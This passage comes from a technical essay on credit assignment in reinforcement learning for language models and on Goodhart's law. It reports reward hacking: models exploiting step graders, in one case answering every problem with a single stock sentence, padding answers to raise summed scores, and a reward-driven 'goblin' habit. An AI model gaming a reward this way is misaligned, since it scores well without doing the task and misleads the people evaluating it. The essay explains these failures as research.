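where b is a baseline, such as the average score. Because probabilities always add up to 1, subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average gradient, but a good one makes it less noisy. In words, the rule makes every action in an episode more probable if the episode scored above the baseline and less probable if it scored below. The recommender's update, with its advantage of 2 minutes, was the special case of an episode with one action.

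Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no knowledge of how the world works. But it multiplies the term for every action by the same number, R(τ) − b, whether or not that action affected the score.

The formula is nevertheless correct on average. If a choice of word doesn't affect the outcome, good and bad scores follow it as often as they follow the alternatives, so the increases and decreases in its probability cancel over enough episodes. The problem is that this takes many episodes.

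### One advantage for every token

*Multi-Reward Hacking* studied GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An earlier standard method, PPO, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the score at every token and uses the prediction as the baseline. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when only the last token receives a score. GRPO drops it and takes the average reward of the group of responses as the baseline. For response i, with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

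Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose correct responses get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and 2 of 8 responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. The table below gives the advantages for other numbers of correct responses.

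| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.66 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.87 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

This crude rule worked well on fairly short answers. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%. Training used 64 responses per question, each limited to 1,024 tokens.

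If the model sets up the right equation, solves it correctly for nine lines and makes an error on the tenth, GRPO makes all ten lines less probable. *Learning from Failures* (2026) observes that failed responses get uniformly negative advantages however much of the work was right. If a correct response followed a dead end for 300 tokens before recovering, each of those tokens still gets an advantage of +1.73.

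An agent that asks questions before it acts has the same problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a medical agent whose only reward is the value of its final decision minus a penalty for each question. This reward doesn't show which question changed the decision, or whether the agent reached a good decision on inadequate evidence. Training can therefore favour an agent that decides after one question and does reasonably well on common cases.

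A group in which every response succeeds or every response fails provides no training signal, because all the advantages are zero. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight responses will contain no correct one. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that updates vanish on the hard prompts where the model most needs guidance. *Learning on the Job* (2025) shows that the average size of the advantage is greatest when the model succeeds half the time, so many engineers choose problems of medium difficulty.

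When only one response in a group succeeds, it gets the largest positive advantage in the table. Everything GRPO learns about success on this prompt then comes from that response, including any incidental wording. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) gives this reliance on one response as the reason updates are noisy when successes are rare.

With graded rewards, even the sign of an advantage can be wrong. Suppose all eight responses are wrong, and a judge gives six of them −1 and the other two −0.5 for being less bad. Those two then get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they had been correct. *CoRPO* (2025) notes that this is common early in training and on difficult tasks. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct response can also get a negative advantage when engineers add other rewards to the one for correctness. Suppose correctness and brevity are worth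 a point each, and a group has four short correct responses, three short wrong ones and one long correct one. The long correct response gets an advantage of −1, the same as the wrong ones.

The original GRPO formula also divides each response's contribution by its length. Each token in a wrong 2,000-token answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty of each token in a wrong 200-token answer, so training discourages long wrong answers less.

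### Why long episodes need many samples

A simple model shows how the noise grows with the length of an episode. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps. Each step independently goes well or badly with even odds, and adds 1 point to the score if it goes well. The engineers see only the total and want to measure the effect of step 40. They compare the average total when step 40 went well with the average total when it went badly. The true difference is 1 point, but the other 99 steps give the total a variance of about 25. With n episodes split evenly between the two cases, the standard error of the measured difference is

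√(25/(n/2) + 25/(n/2)) = 10/√n

Reducing this to 0.5, half the size of the effect, takes 400 episodes. With 10 steps instead of 100, it would take 36. If the engineers could score step 40 separately, one episode of each kind would be enough.

A pass-or-fail reward makes a single step's effect harder to measure. If the agent needs at least 51 points to pass, step 40 changes the result in only about 8% of episodes, and measuring its effect with the same relative precision takes more than 600 episodes. GRPO's group average doesn't help, because it removes the differences between easy and hard prompts but not the random variation from the other steps.

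Episodes have become much longer since *DeepSeekMath*. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models. It reports that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition. In one set-up for SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, agents averaged about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns.

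These figures overstate the difficulty somewhat, because most tokens follow almost automatically from the ones before. Zhang estimates that a competition problem has 20 to 100 real decision points and a software task has 20 to more than 100 turns. Also, if the same kind of step occurs in many problems, the same parameters control it, so the 400 episodes can come from all of those problems. This is probably why GRPO works as well as it does with groups of 8 or 64.

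No general rule links the length of an episode to the noise. Zhang puts the signal-to-noise ratio per action at roughly 100 times worse for 100 turns than for one, but later says that no universal multiplier exists. The later statement is right, because the calculation above assumes that steps are independent and equally important. If a single early choice settled the outcome, its effect would stand out after a few episodes, no matter how many steps followed.

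### When logs cannot settle the question

More episodes always help in the model above. Zhang proves that in other cases no number of logged episodes is enough to determine an action's effect, and sometimes not even the effect's sign.

An example shows how the proof works. A maintenance agent sees a status light that is red or green with equal probability, but its text log does not record the light. The agent restarts the machine when the light is red and leaves it alone when the light is green, and every episode succeeds. The situations therefore look identical in the log, which shows a restart in half of them and success in all of them. The table shows two worlds that would both produce this log.

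| | Restart on red (seen) | Leave on red (never seen) | Restart on green (never seen) | Leave on green (seen) | Average effect of restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Success | Failure | Success | Success | +0.5 |
| World 2 | Success | Success | Failure | Success | −0.5 |

In the first world, restarting always works, and leaving the machine alone fails half the time. In the second it is the other way round. Any method that uses only the log must give the same answer for both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one.

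The proof works only if the agent's choice is linked to something missing from the log. If the agent had chosen at random, with probabilities that depended only on the text, its restarts would have been spread evenly over red and green lights, and the effect would have appeared in the success rates. GRPO usually avoids this problem because the policy samples its actions from probabilities that depend only on what it has observed. The result matters more when a person or a language model reads old transcripts and decides which step deserved the credit.

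Zhang also proves that engineers can estimate the effect without bias if they restore the exact state that preceded the action and run both options. Copying the text alone is not enough when files, web pages or a user's mood have changed since.

### How poor credit shows in a training run

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of an irrelevant trait growing along with a rewarded one. ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The reward for this personality was meant to encourage playful language, but in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

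Poor credit assignment explains only part of the problem. The reward itself favoured mentions of creatures, so even perfect credit assignment would have reinforced them under the Nerdy prompt. But OpenAI applied the reward only with that prompt, and mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The same parameters produce the model's style in both settings, and nothing in the update confined the change to one of them. OpenAI also found creature words in the data it used for later training, which may have spread the behaviour further. Complaints from users and staff revealed the problem, which no training metric or evaluation had flagged.

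Other signs are easier to measure. One is a rising share of groups with identical rewards, which means that more of the computation produces no learning. The average reward can hide this if the model is mastering easy prompts while never solving hard ones. Another sign is repetition, as in the "echo trap" Zhang describes in experiments with a system called RAGEN, where agents that received only one score per episode settled into repeating a few safe behaviours. Zhang treats this as a failure seen in one study rather than a general law.

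Engineers who suspect that a habit is a by-product can remove it from a sample of responses and score them again. If the scores fall, the reward is reinforcing the habit, as it did with the goblins. If the scores stay the same, the habit probably spread by chance or through shared parameters. Repeating the training run with different random seeds helps separate the two explanations, because a habit that arose by chance is unlikely to appear every time.

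## Giving finer credit, and what it costs

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. A finer method has to estimate how much each step changed the chance of success. Suppose a model solves a math problem in 40% of its attempts, and one failed attempt has five steps with an error in the third.

| Step | Chance of success after it | Credit for the step | Credit from the outcome alone |
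|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 0.40 | – | – |
| 1. Defines the unknowns | 0.50 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| 2. Sets up the right equation | 0.70 | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| 3. Drops a minus sign | 0.10 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| 4. Solves the altered equation | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.40 |
| 5. States a wrong answer | 0 | −0.05 | −0.40 |

Each step's credit is the chance of success after it minus the chance before it. The five credits add up to −0.40, which is the final score of 0 minus the 0.40 expected at the start. Outcome-only credit assigns the full −0.40 to every step (GRPO also divides it by the standard deviation), so training discourages setting up the right equation as strongly as it discourages dropping the minus sign. The hard part is filling in the second column.

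### Critics

PPO's critic learns to predict the final score from a partial answer by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the scores that answers get. One pass through the critic then gives an estimate at every token, but the critic and its optimiser take up about 112 GB of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, tested the accuracy of these estimates. They had the model finish each partial answer 256 times and took the share of correct results as the true chance of success. The critic's predictions came within 0.05 of that share for at most about 65% of steps. When they used the critic to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. Yet the critic did well on the usual diagnostic, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in scores. A critic can probably achieve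 that by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't judge individual steps.

Engineers can also choose how much to rely on the critic. At one extreme, a step's credit is the change in the predicted score, as in the table. At the other, it is the final score minus the prediction made just before the step. Step 2 would then get −0.50 in this failed attempt even though it helped, and only its average credit over many attempts would be correct. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the second setting worked best for PPO, which suggests that the critic's later predictions added more error than information.

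### Restarting from the middle of an answer

Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO replaces the critic with more sampling. It feeds the model its own partial answer, generates nine continuations from that point and averages their scores to estimate the partial answer's value. All the tokens in a step share one advantage. The model does not train directly on the continuations.

Nine continuations give a rough estimate, with a standard error of up to 0.17. In the example, the drop of 0.60 at step 3 would stand out at more than three standard errors, while the gain of 0.10 at step 1 would be too small to distinguish from noise. But the errors don't lean systematically in either direction, so they average out over many answers.

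VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and three other methods on competition and grade-school mathematics problems. Each training iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in two-thirds of the time PPO took on the larger model and a third of the time on the smaller one.

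Those answers had at most 1,024 tokens, and the amount of text to generate grows quickly with length. Estimating the chance of success at the start and after each of the first four steps of a five-step answer takes as much generation as about 27 full answers. For a 50-step answer, it takes as much as about 230, and each of those answers is also longer. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, so much of this generation is used to measure differences close to zero.

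### When a comparison measures cause

Restarting a run from a saved state with a different action can be a valid experiment. Zhang's result on restored states requires both branches to start from the same state, including anything hidden that affects what happens next. The alternative action must be drawn from a stated probability distribution. After that action, both branches must use the same policy, time limit, scoring and rules for randomness. The average difference in score is then an unbiased estimate of the action's causal effect.

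A step's effect is always relative to the alternative it is compared with. Step 3 lowers the chance of success by 0.60 compared with the steps the model would typically write at that point, and by 0.75 compared with a correct step that leads to success 85% of the time. Compared with an equally damaging slip, it doesn't lower the chance at all. Two methods can therefore give the same step different credit without either being wrong.

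For a written solution, restoring the text nearly restores the state, though feeding the text back in may not exactly reproduce the model's internal state at the moment it stopped. Zhang recommends running supposedly identical branches several times to see how much they differ. For an agent that edits files or books flights, engineers need a snapshot of the environment as well as the conversation.

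Without reruns from restored states, a critic's or judge's score is only a prediction. A critic that has learned that the phrase "let me check" is common in failing answers may mark down a step containing it, even when the check raised the chance of success. Its scores can still be useful for training, but engineers should compare them with such reruns before saying that a step caused a failure. Even when nothing unrecorded influenced which step was taken, old logs can support a causal claim only if both the step and its alternative occurred in comparable situations.

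### Redistributing rewards and removing steps

Reward redistribution splits a delayed reward into smaller rewards for individual steps. In RUDDER, a 2019 method by Arjona-Medina and colleagues that Zhang describes, a network predicts the final score from the episode so far, and each step receives the change in the prediction. With perfect predictions, the step rewards in the example would match the third column of the table. SPA-RL does this for language-model agents with a network so small that it adds almost no computation. Redistribution needs little computation because it doesn't rerun episodes, but for the same reason it rewards steps that predict success whether or not they contribute to it.

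Counterfactual methods estimate how the outcome would have changed if a step had been removed or replaced. SPRO removes one step at a time and re-estimates the chance of a correct answer. Its reported training efficiency was 3.4 times that of GRPO. For agents, methods such as C3 use a language model to predict the rest of the episode with one turn replaced, which avoids rerunning the environment but makes the credit depend on the model's predictions.

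Removing one step at a time also fails when steps can substitute for each other. Suppose an agent can find a bug either by reading the error log or by running the tests, and it does both. Removing either step doesn't change the outcome, so each gets zero credit, even though the agent needed at least one of them to succeed. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, fixes this by averaging a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could have been added. Here, only the first check added changes the outcome, and each check comes first in half the orders, so each gets half the credit.

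An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of steps, which means 32 scores for five steps and about a million for twenty. SCAR, a method for reasoning tasks, estimates the values from a sample of subsets. SHARP applies the same idea to teams of agents, with a reported average improvement of 14.1% over other multi-agent methods. The idea suits written reasoning less well than teams, because removing steps, say 2 and 5, often leaves a solution that no model would write.

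### Credit by turn for agents

For an agent, the natural unit for assigning credit is usually the turn, meaning one response or tool call and the result. ArCHer, an early turn-level method, trains a critic to estimate the value of whole turns and uses those estimates to train the tokens within each turn. AgentPRM also learns turn values from ordinary episodes, and according to Zhang it needed one eighth as many samples as labelling steps by rerunning them.

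GiGPO avoids a critic by comparing episodes that pass through the same state. Suppose ten attempts at a shopping task reach the same results page. Six refine the search, and five of them succeed. The other four click the first item, and one succeeds. The average success rate from this page is 0.60, so refining the search gets an average credit of +0.23 and clicking gets −0.35. The method adds little computation, but it only works when states recur, and two pages that look the same may differ in basket contents or login session.

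To judge turns that can't be checked at the time, SWEET-RL gives the critic information the agent lacks, such as the correct answer. The agent still learns to act without that information. CARL updates only on the turns where the policy was most uncertain, and in its developers' tests it matched full training with 72% fewer gradient updates. However, uncertainty is a rough guide to a turn's importance, because an agent can be confidently wrong at the turn that matters most.

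### Borrowing a stronger model's judgement

If a stronger model is available, it can give feedback on every token the learner writes. The learner produces an answer, and the stronger model, or teacher, calculates the probability it would have given each token at that point. A simple credit for a token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the learner's. If the learner gave the wrong sign in step 3 a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 3%, the token's credit is ln(0.03/0.60), or about −3.0. Because the learner writes the answers, it gets feedback on its own mistakes.

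The teacher needs only one pass over each answer, with no continuations. However, its probabilities measure agreement with the teacher, so a correct but unusual step may score badly. Zhang therefore places OPID, which combines this kind of teaching with an outcome reward, outside the core methods of credit assignment. A teacher is also of little use to a developer whose model is already the strongest available.

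### Grading each step adds something to game

A process reward model scores each step of an answer. Some learn from people's step-by-step corrections, and others from labels that record how often continuations from a step reached the right answer. Much of the early enthusiasm came from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which process reward models were better than outcome-trained ones at picking the best of 500 solutions, whatever the amount of training data. In that test, the model writing the solutions was not learning from the reward model. When a model does learn from it, the reward model becomes another proxy, and the model can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

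In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on hard competition problems using only a step grader's scores. With the Skywork grader, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. When they rephrased the trained model's answers to new problems without changing the mathematics, 43% of the gain in score disappeared, so a good part of what the model had learned was style.

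With a grader from the Qwen family, the score reached the maximum within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The grader looks for the first wrong step, and that sentence contains none. The same grader had resisted a different attack, in which Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of tokens that raise the score of bad answers, so resistance to one attack is weak evidence of resistance to another. The problems were also very hard for such a small model, which left little correct reasoning to reinforce. The experiment is therefore better evidence that graders can be exploited than that they are useless on problems of suitable difficulty.

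Reinforcement learning normally adds up the step scores, which favours padding. Suppose a grader gives 0.5 to every harmless step and −1 to an error. Four sound steps and an error total 1.0, and adding ten harmless restatements raises the total to 6.0. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the lowest step score instead, which stays at −1 however much padding the model adds. Steps up to and including the worst one receive this score, and later steps receive nothing.

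In the experiments, training on the sum collapsed almost immediately, and the model learned to write thinking steps without solving the problem. Training on the minimum matched the results of answer-checking in about 30% as many training steps. The best model, which also used checked answers for a tenth of the data, averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks. However, some long, repetitive answers passed the answer check, and training on them caused a collapse within five updates.

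Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) report the most favourable recent result in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems and rewarded it for the share of its steps that matched a reference solution. The table compares this with rewarding the final answer and with two mixtures. Validity is the share of 45 sampled answers whose reasoning had no contradictions or unsupported jumps.

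| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | not measured |

In Palandye and colleagues' own results, the model trained on step rewards wrote longer solutions and contradicted itself more often, although they describe its reasoning as more valid. Putting a small weight on the final answer lowered accuracy by less than three points and was associated with much better reasoning, but 45 answers from one small model is weak evidence. Their step reward was harder to fool than a learned grader because it compared calculations with a known solution.

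These results conflict less than they seem to. When a learned grader was the only source of reward, training failed in both of Tiwari and colleagues' runs. It also failed when Cheng and colleagues added up the step scores, but worked when they used the lowest score instead. The best results came when a reference solution or some checked answers kept the step rewards tied to correctness. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ties them by comparing step scores only among answers with the same outcome. If two wrong answers have step scores of 0.9 and 0.7, subtracting their mean gives rewards of +0.1 and −0.1, so wrong answers gain nothing on average from fluent reasoning.

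Theory also gives a reason to doubt that step grades are essential. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from step grades by at most a factor polynomial in episode length. They conclude that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms. A polynomial factor can still be large, however. If it were the square of the length, episodes of 100 steps would need 10,000 times as much data. Jia and colleagues also show that the advantages of any policy can serve as an ideal step reward, which supports estimating how a step changes the chance of success rather than grading how it looks.

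### Components that pay one another

Researchers faced a version of the same problem in the 1970s, when John Holland developed classifier systems, programs made of many small rules that activate one another. In an early scheme called the bucket brigade, a rule that produced a good output received credit and passed some of it back to the rule that had activated it, which did the same. Useful chains of rules were supposed to accumulate credit without anyone tracing the whole chain. But a rule could also earn credit by activating useful rules that would have run anyway. These parasitic rules were hard to remove, and some researchers stopped passing credit between rules and scored entire sets of rules instead.

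In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski argues that every scheme for assigning credit needs a model of what causes what. A company with falling profits can decide whom to blame only because it knows something about how its products, costs and sales are connected. A critic is also a model, though it predicts only the score. Even treating each game of chess as a separate episode assumes that the moves in one game do not affect the result of the next.

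The policy gradient is the obvious objection to this argument, because it gives every action credit for the rewards that follow and lets the errors cancel out. Demski accepts that this works, but with much noisier updates and an assumption that similar situations keep recurring. Evolution also improves organisms without predicting anything, because some die and others survive. The argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about how efficiently a system can learn than about whether it can learn at all. A learner can manage with a very crude model if it can run enough trials, and most of the methods in this section use a better model to reduce the number of trials needed.

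### Choosing a method

No study has settled whether a fixed amount of computing is better used for more episodes or for finer credit. Zhang conjectures that finer credit becomes worth the extra computing as episodes get longer, which is consistent with noise growing with episode length.

| Situation | Start with | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers with an automatic check | Outcome-only credit and more samples | Sound steps in failed answers get blamed |
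| Long written answers, ample computing | Continuations from a few points in each answer | Generation costs rise steeply with length |
| Agents whose environment can be restored | Reruns from snapshots at a few important turns | Each reset can take seconds or minutes |
| Agents whose environment cannot be restored | A turn-level critic, ideally with extra information during training | Credit is a prediction |
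| Little computing, states that often recur | Comparing episodes that pass through the same state | Hidden differences between states |

If a stronger teacher exists, it is worth trying before the options that take more resources. A learned step grader makes most sense when a checker can also confirm at least some of the final answers. If restoring the environment is possible but slow, engineers can train with a critic that needs little compute, then rerun a small sample of turns to check whether the critic's credits at least have the right sign.

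## Why a proxy comes apart from what it stands for

Tiwari and colleagues' step graders gave rising scores to a model whose answers were almost all wrong. Goodhart's law is the general statement of this problem. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) credit its best-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording leaves out why a measure fails and how soon, and the reasons differ from case to case.

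### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the statistical link between a proxy and a goal. The four often occur together.

In the *regressional* case, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose a developer samples 400 answers to a question and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The answer is probably good, but its score is probably higher than it deserves.

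In the *extremal* case, the proxy works in ordinary conditions and fails in unusual ones. A reward model might be trained on answers of 50 to 300 words, where the longer ones were usually better. It has no data on 3,000-word answers, but a policy that optimises it may well start writing them. The proxy may fail because it is too simple, like a straight line fitted to the first part of a curve, or because its relationship to the goal changes beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit.

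In the *causal* case, acting on the proxy changes the conditions that made it informative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose user has a fixed underlying taste but comes to want whatever the recommender has been showing. They scored 100,000 versions of the recommender with a test that got the user's taste right but underestimated this drift. The test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the true scores, but the version with the best test score had a true score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. This is a toy model with one user, but it shows that a proxy can correlate well with the true score across all candidates and still select a poor one.

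In the *adversarial* case, other people respond to the proxy. Video makers who learn that a site ranks by watch time can stretch their videos. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point to false medical cures as content that ranking algorithms wrongly rank highly because it attracts engagement. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a story in which the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

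### Why a score of 4 can mean a quality of 2

In a simple regressional case, the proxy score is M = G + X, where G is an output's true quality and X is the proxy's error. Suppose G and X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About one output in 430 then has a proxy score of 4 or more.

For an output that scores exactly 4, the expected quality and the expected error must add up to 4. The two have the same distribution, so neither contributes more than the other on average, and each is 2. The proxy overstates this output's quality by 2 points even though its errors average zero over all outputs. More generally,

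E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

when both have mean zero. Halving the error's standard deviation would raise the expected quality from 2 to 3.2. Manheim and Garrabrant note that no choice of measure avoids the effect altogether, because every inexact measure has some error to select for.

With this kind of failure, stricter selection still improves quality, but by less than designers expect. An output that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3, so expected quality rises half as fast as the score. Something else has to go wrong for quality to fall as the score rises.

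### When the errors have heavy tails

One possibility is that very large errors are too common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential. If errors are normally distributed, an error of six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one of three. With a typical power law, which is heavy-tailed, doubling the size of an error might make it only six times rarer, however large it already is.

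El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse how this affects M = G + X. In one of their cases, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error has a probability density proportional to x^(−β). The table gives the average quality of outputs that pass various thresholds when β is 3.5 and the smallest possible error is at most 0.1.

| Score required | Average quality |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.88 |
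| 2 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.52 |

Mild selection works very well, but strict selection undoes nearly all of the gain. This is because a score of 10 requires an error of at least 9, and errors that large are almost as likely for a bad output as for a good one.

Among the top scorers, score and quality are negatively related. If errors follow a power law with exponent β, outputs of quality g that pass a threshold m have an average score of m + (m − g)/(β − 2). With a threshold of 3, the worst outputs that pass have an average score of 5.0, and the best have an average of 4.3. This is because a worse output needs a larger error to pass, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error tends to exceed it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart's law, as distinct from the weak form, in which further optimisation is merely useless.

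How strictly one can select on a proxy could depend heavily on how its error is distributed. Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with quality over all outputs. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rules, if the error is normal, the proxy remains useful for selecting outputs down to the top one in 50 billion. If the error follows a power law, selecting more strictly than the top 14% may be counterproductive. But if quality has a heavier tail than the error, the highest scores mostly reflect real quality, and the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter.

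All these results assume that error and quality are independent, which they seldom are. Suppose quality is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs within one point of average quality and is zero for all others. Both distributions have light tails, yet nearly all the very high scores go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so the average quality of the selected outputs stays below 1 however strict the selection. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a case in which quality falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because the largest errors occur mainly where quality is low.

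### Why a KL penalty may not be enough

A KL penalty is the usual safeguard against a faulty proxy, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it can fail. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any reward level and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds that level while staying within that limit. If true utility is light-tailed, such a policy can be almost no better than the reference policy.

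The proof works by making very rare, high-reward outputs more common. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is t^(−3), so one output in a trillion has a reward above 10,000. A new policy produces such outputs one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. This adds at least 10 points to the average reward. The divergence is about 0.001 × ln(10⁹) − 0.001, or 0.02 nats, far less than the 0.37 nats needed to move the recommender from even odds to 90% compilations. Producing outputs with rewards above a million once in 100,000 times gives the same gain with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Quality barely changes, because almost all the outputs are the same as before.

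Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty can raise true utility without limit if the error and utility are independent, both are light-tailed, and utility is unbounded above.

They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of text written by a chat model looked approximately normally distributed. An automated search for inputs that the larger model scores highly found one with a score of about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. Producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats and raise the average by only about 0.02, so the theorem's shortcut was not worthwhile for that model. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it cannot rule out heavier tails elsewhere.

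The theorem shows that a bad policy exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Capping the reward also prevents this failure, but it can cause another. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. Kwa and colleagues conclude only that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

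### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such policies exist, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. Designers might hope to find a proxy with this property, even if it is incomplete.

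"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all. When this proxy ranks one outcome above another, the gap is at least one point, and counting the kitchen would add at most one point to the lower-ranked outcome. The two outcomes may therefore tie on the true reward, but their order never reverses.

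That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten. The proxy scores them 1 and 0.9, but the owner values them at 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies with nearly the highest possible proxy reward, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help.

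The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. The proof relies on expected reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. For any finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, partly informative unhackable proxies always exist.

The definition is very strict. A proxy fails if it misranks a single pair of policies, however slightly, even if training would never produce one or both of them. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem therefore rules out certifying a proxy as safe, but it doesn't show how often proxies do harm.

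### What happens to the things a proxy omits

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's 2020 paper *Consequences of Misaligned AI* predicts that optimising an incomplete proxy does harm by reducing what the proxy leaves out. The model treats the world as a list of features, each with a minimum value. Increasing any feature uses limited resources. The proxy rises with each feature it includes and is unaffected by the rest. If optimisation reaches the proxy's highest value, every omitted feature ends at its minimum.

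The proxy reaches its highest value only when every omitted feature is at its minimum. To see why, suppose one omitted feature is still above its minimum. Reducing it slightly frees resources without lowering the proxy, and using them on an included feature raises the proxy. The proxy was therefore not yet at its highest value.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, but the proxy is happiness alone. Resources limit the two features to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither can fall below zero. At the starting point (3, 3), some resources are unused, so happiness can rise to about 3.6 without reducing beauty, which raises true utility from 6 to about 6.6. After that, raising happiness further requires reducing beauty. Maximizing the proxy ends at about (4.25, 0), where true utility is about 4.25.

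Starting from (2, 2), the same process ends at the same point, but utility now rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. So losing every omitted feature doesn't always leave people worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a further condition under which true utility falls below any given level, but Neth points out that this happens only if the minimums are low enough. The condition also excludes any utility function with a lower bound.

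Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, requires that some feature the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then always leads to a state worse than the starting one. A university department that counts publications would meet the condition if its papers now have some significance and no number of insignificant papers could make up for losing it.

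Both versions describe only where optimisation ends, not how fast the decline happens, and real training usually stops long before the end. The model also assumes that every feature competes for resources. If writing clearly helps a chatbot reason correctly, optimising a proxy for correctness may also improve clarity, even though the proxy doesn't measure it. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises a related theorem by Wang and Huang, which states that an agent optimising a limited evaluation must under-invest in the aspects of quality that the evaluation leaves out.

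### A geometric account

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* why true reward often rises before it falls. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Each reward function is a direction in this space, and training moves the policy as far as possible in the proxy's direction.

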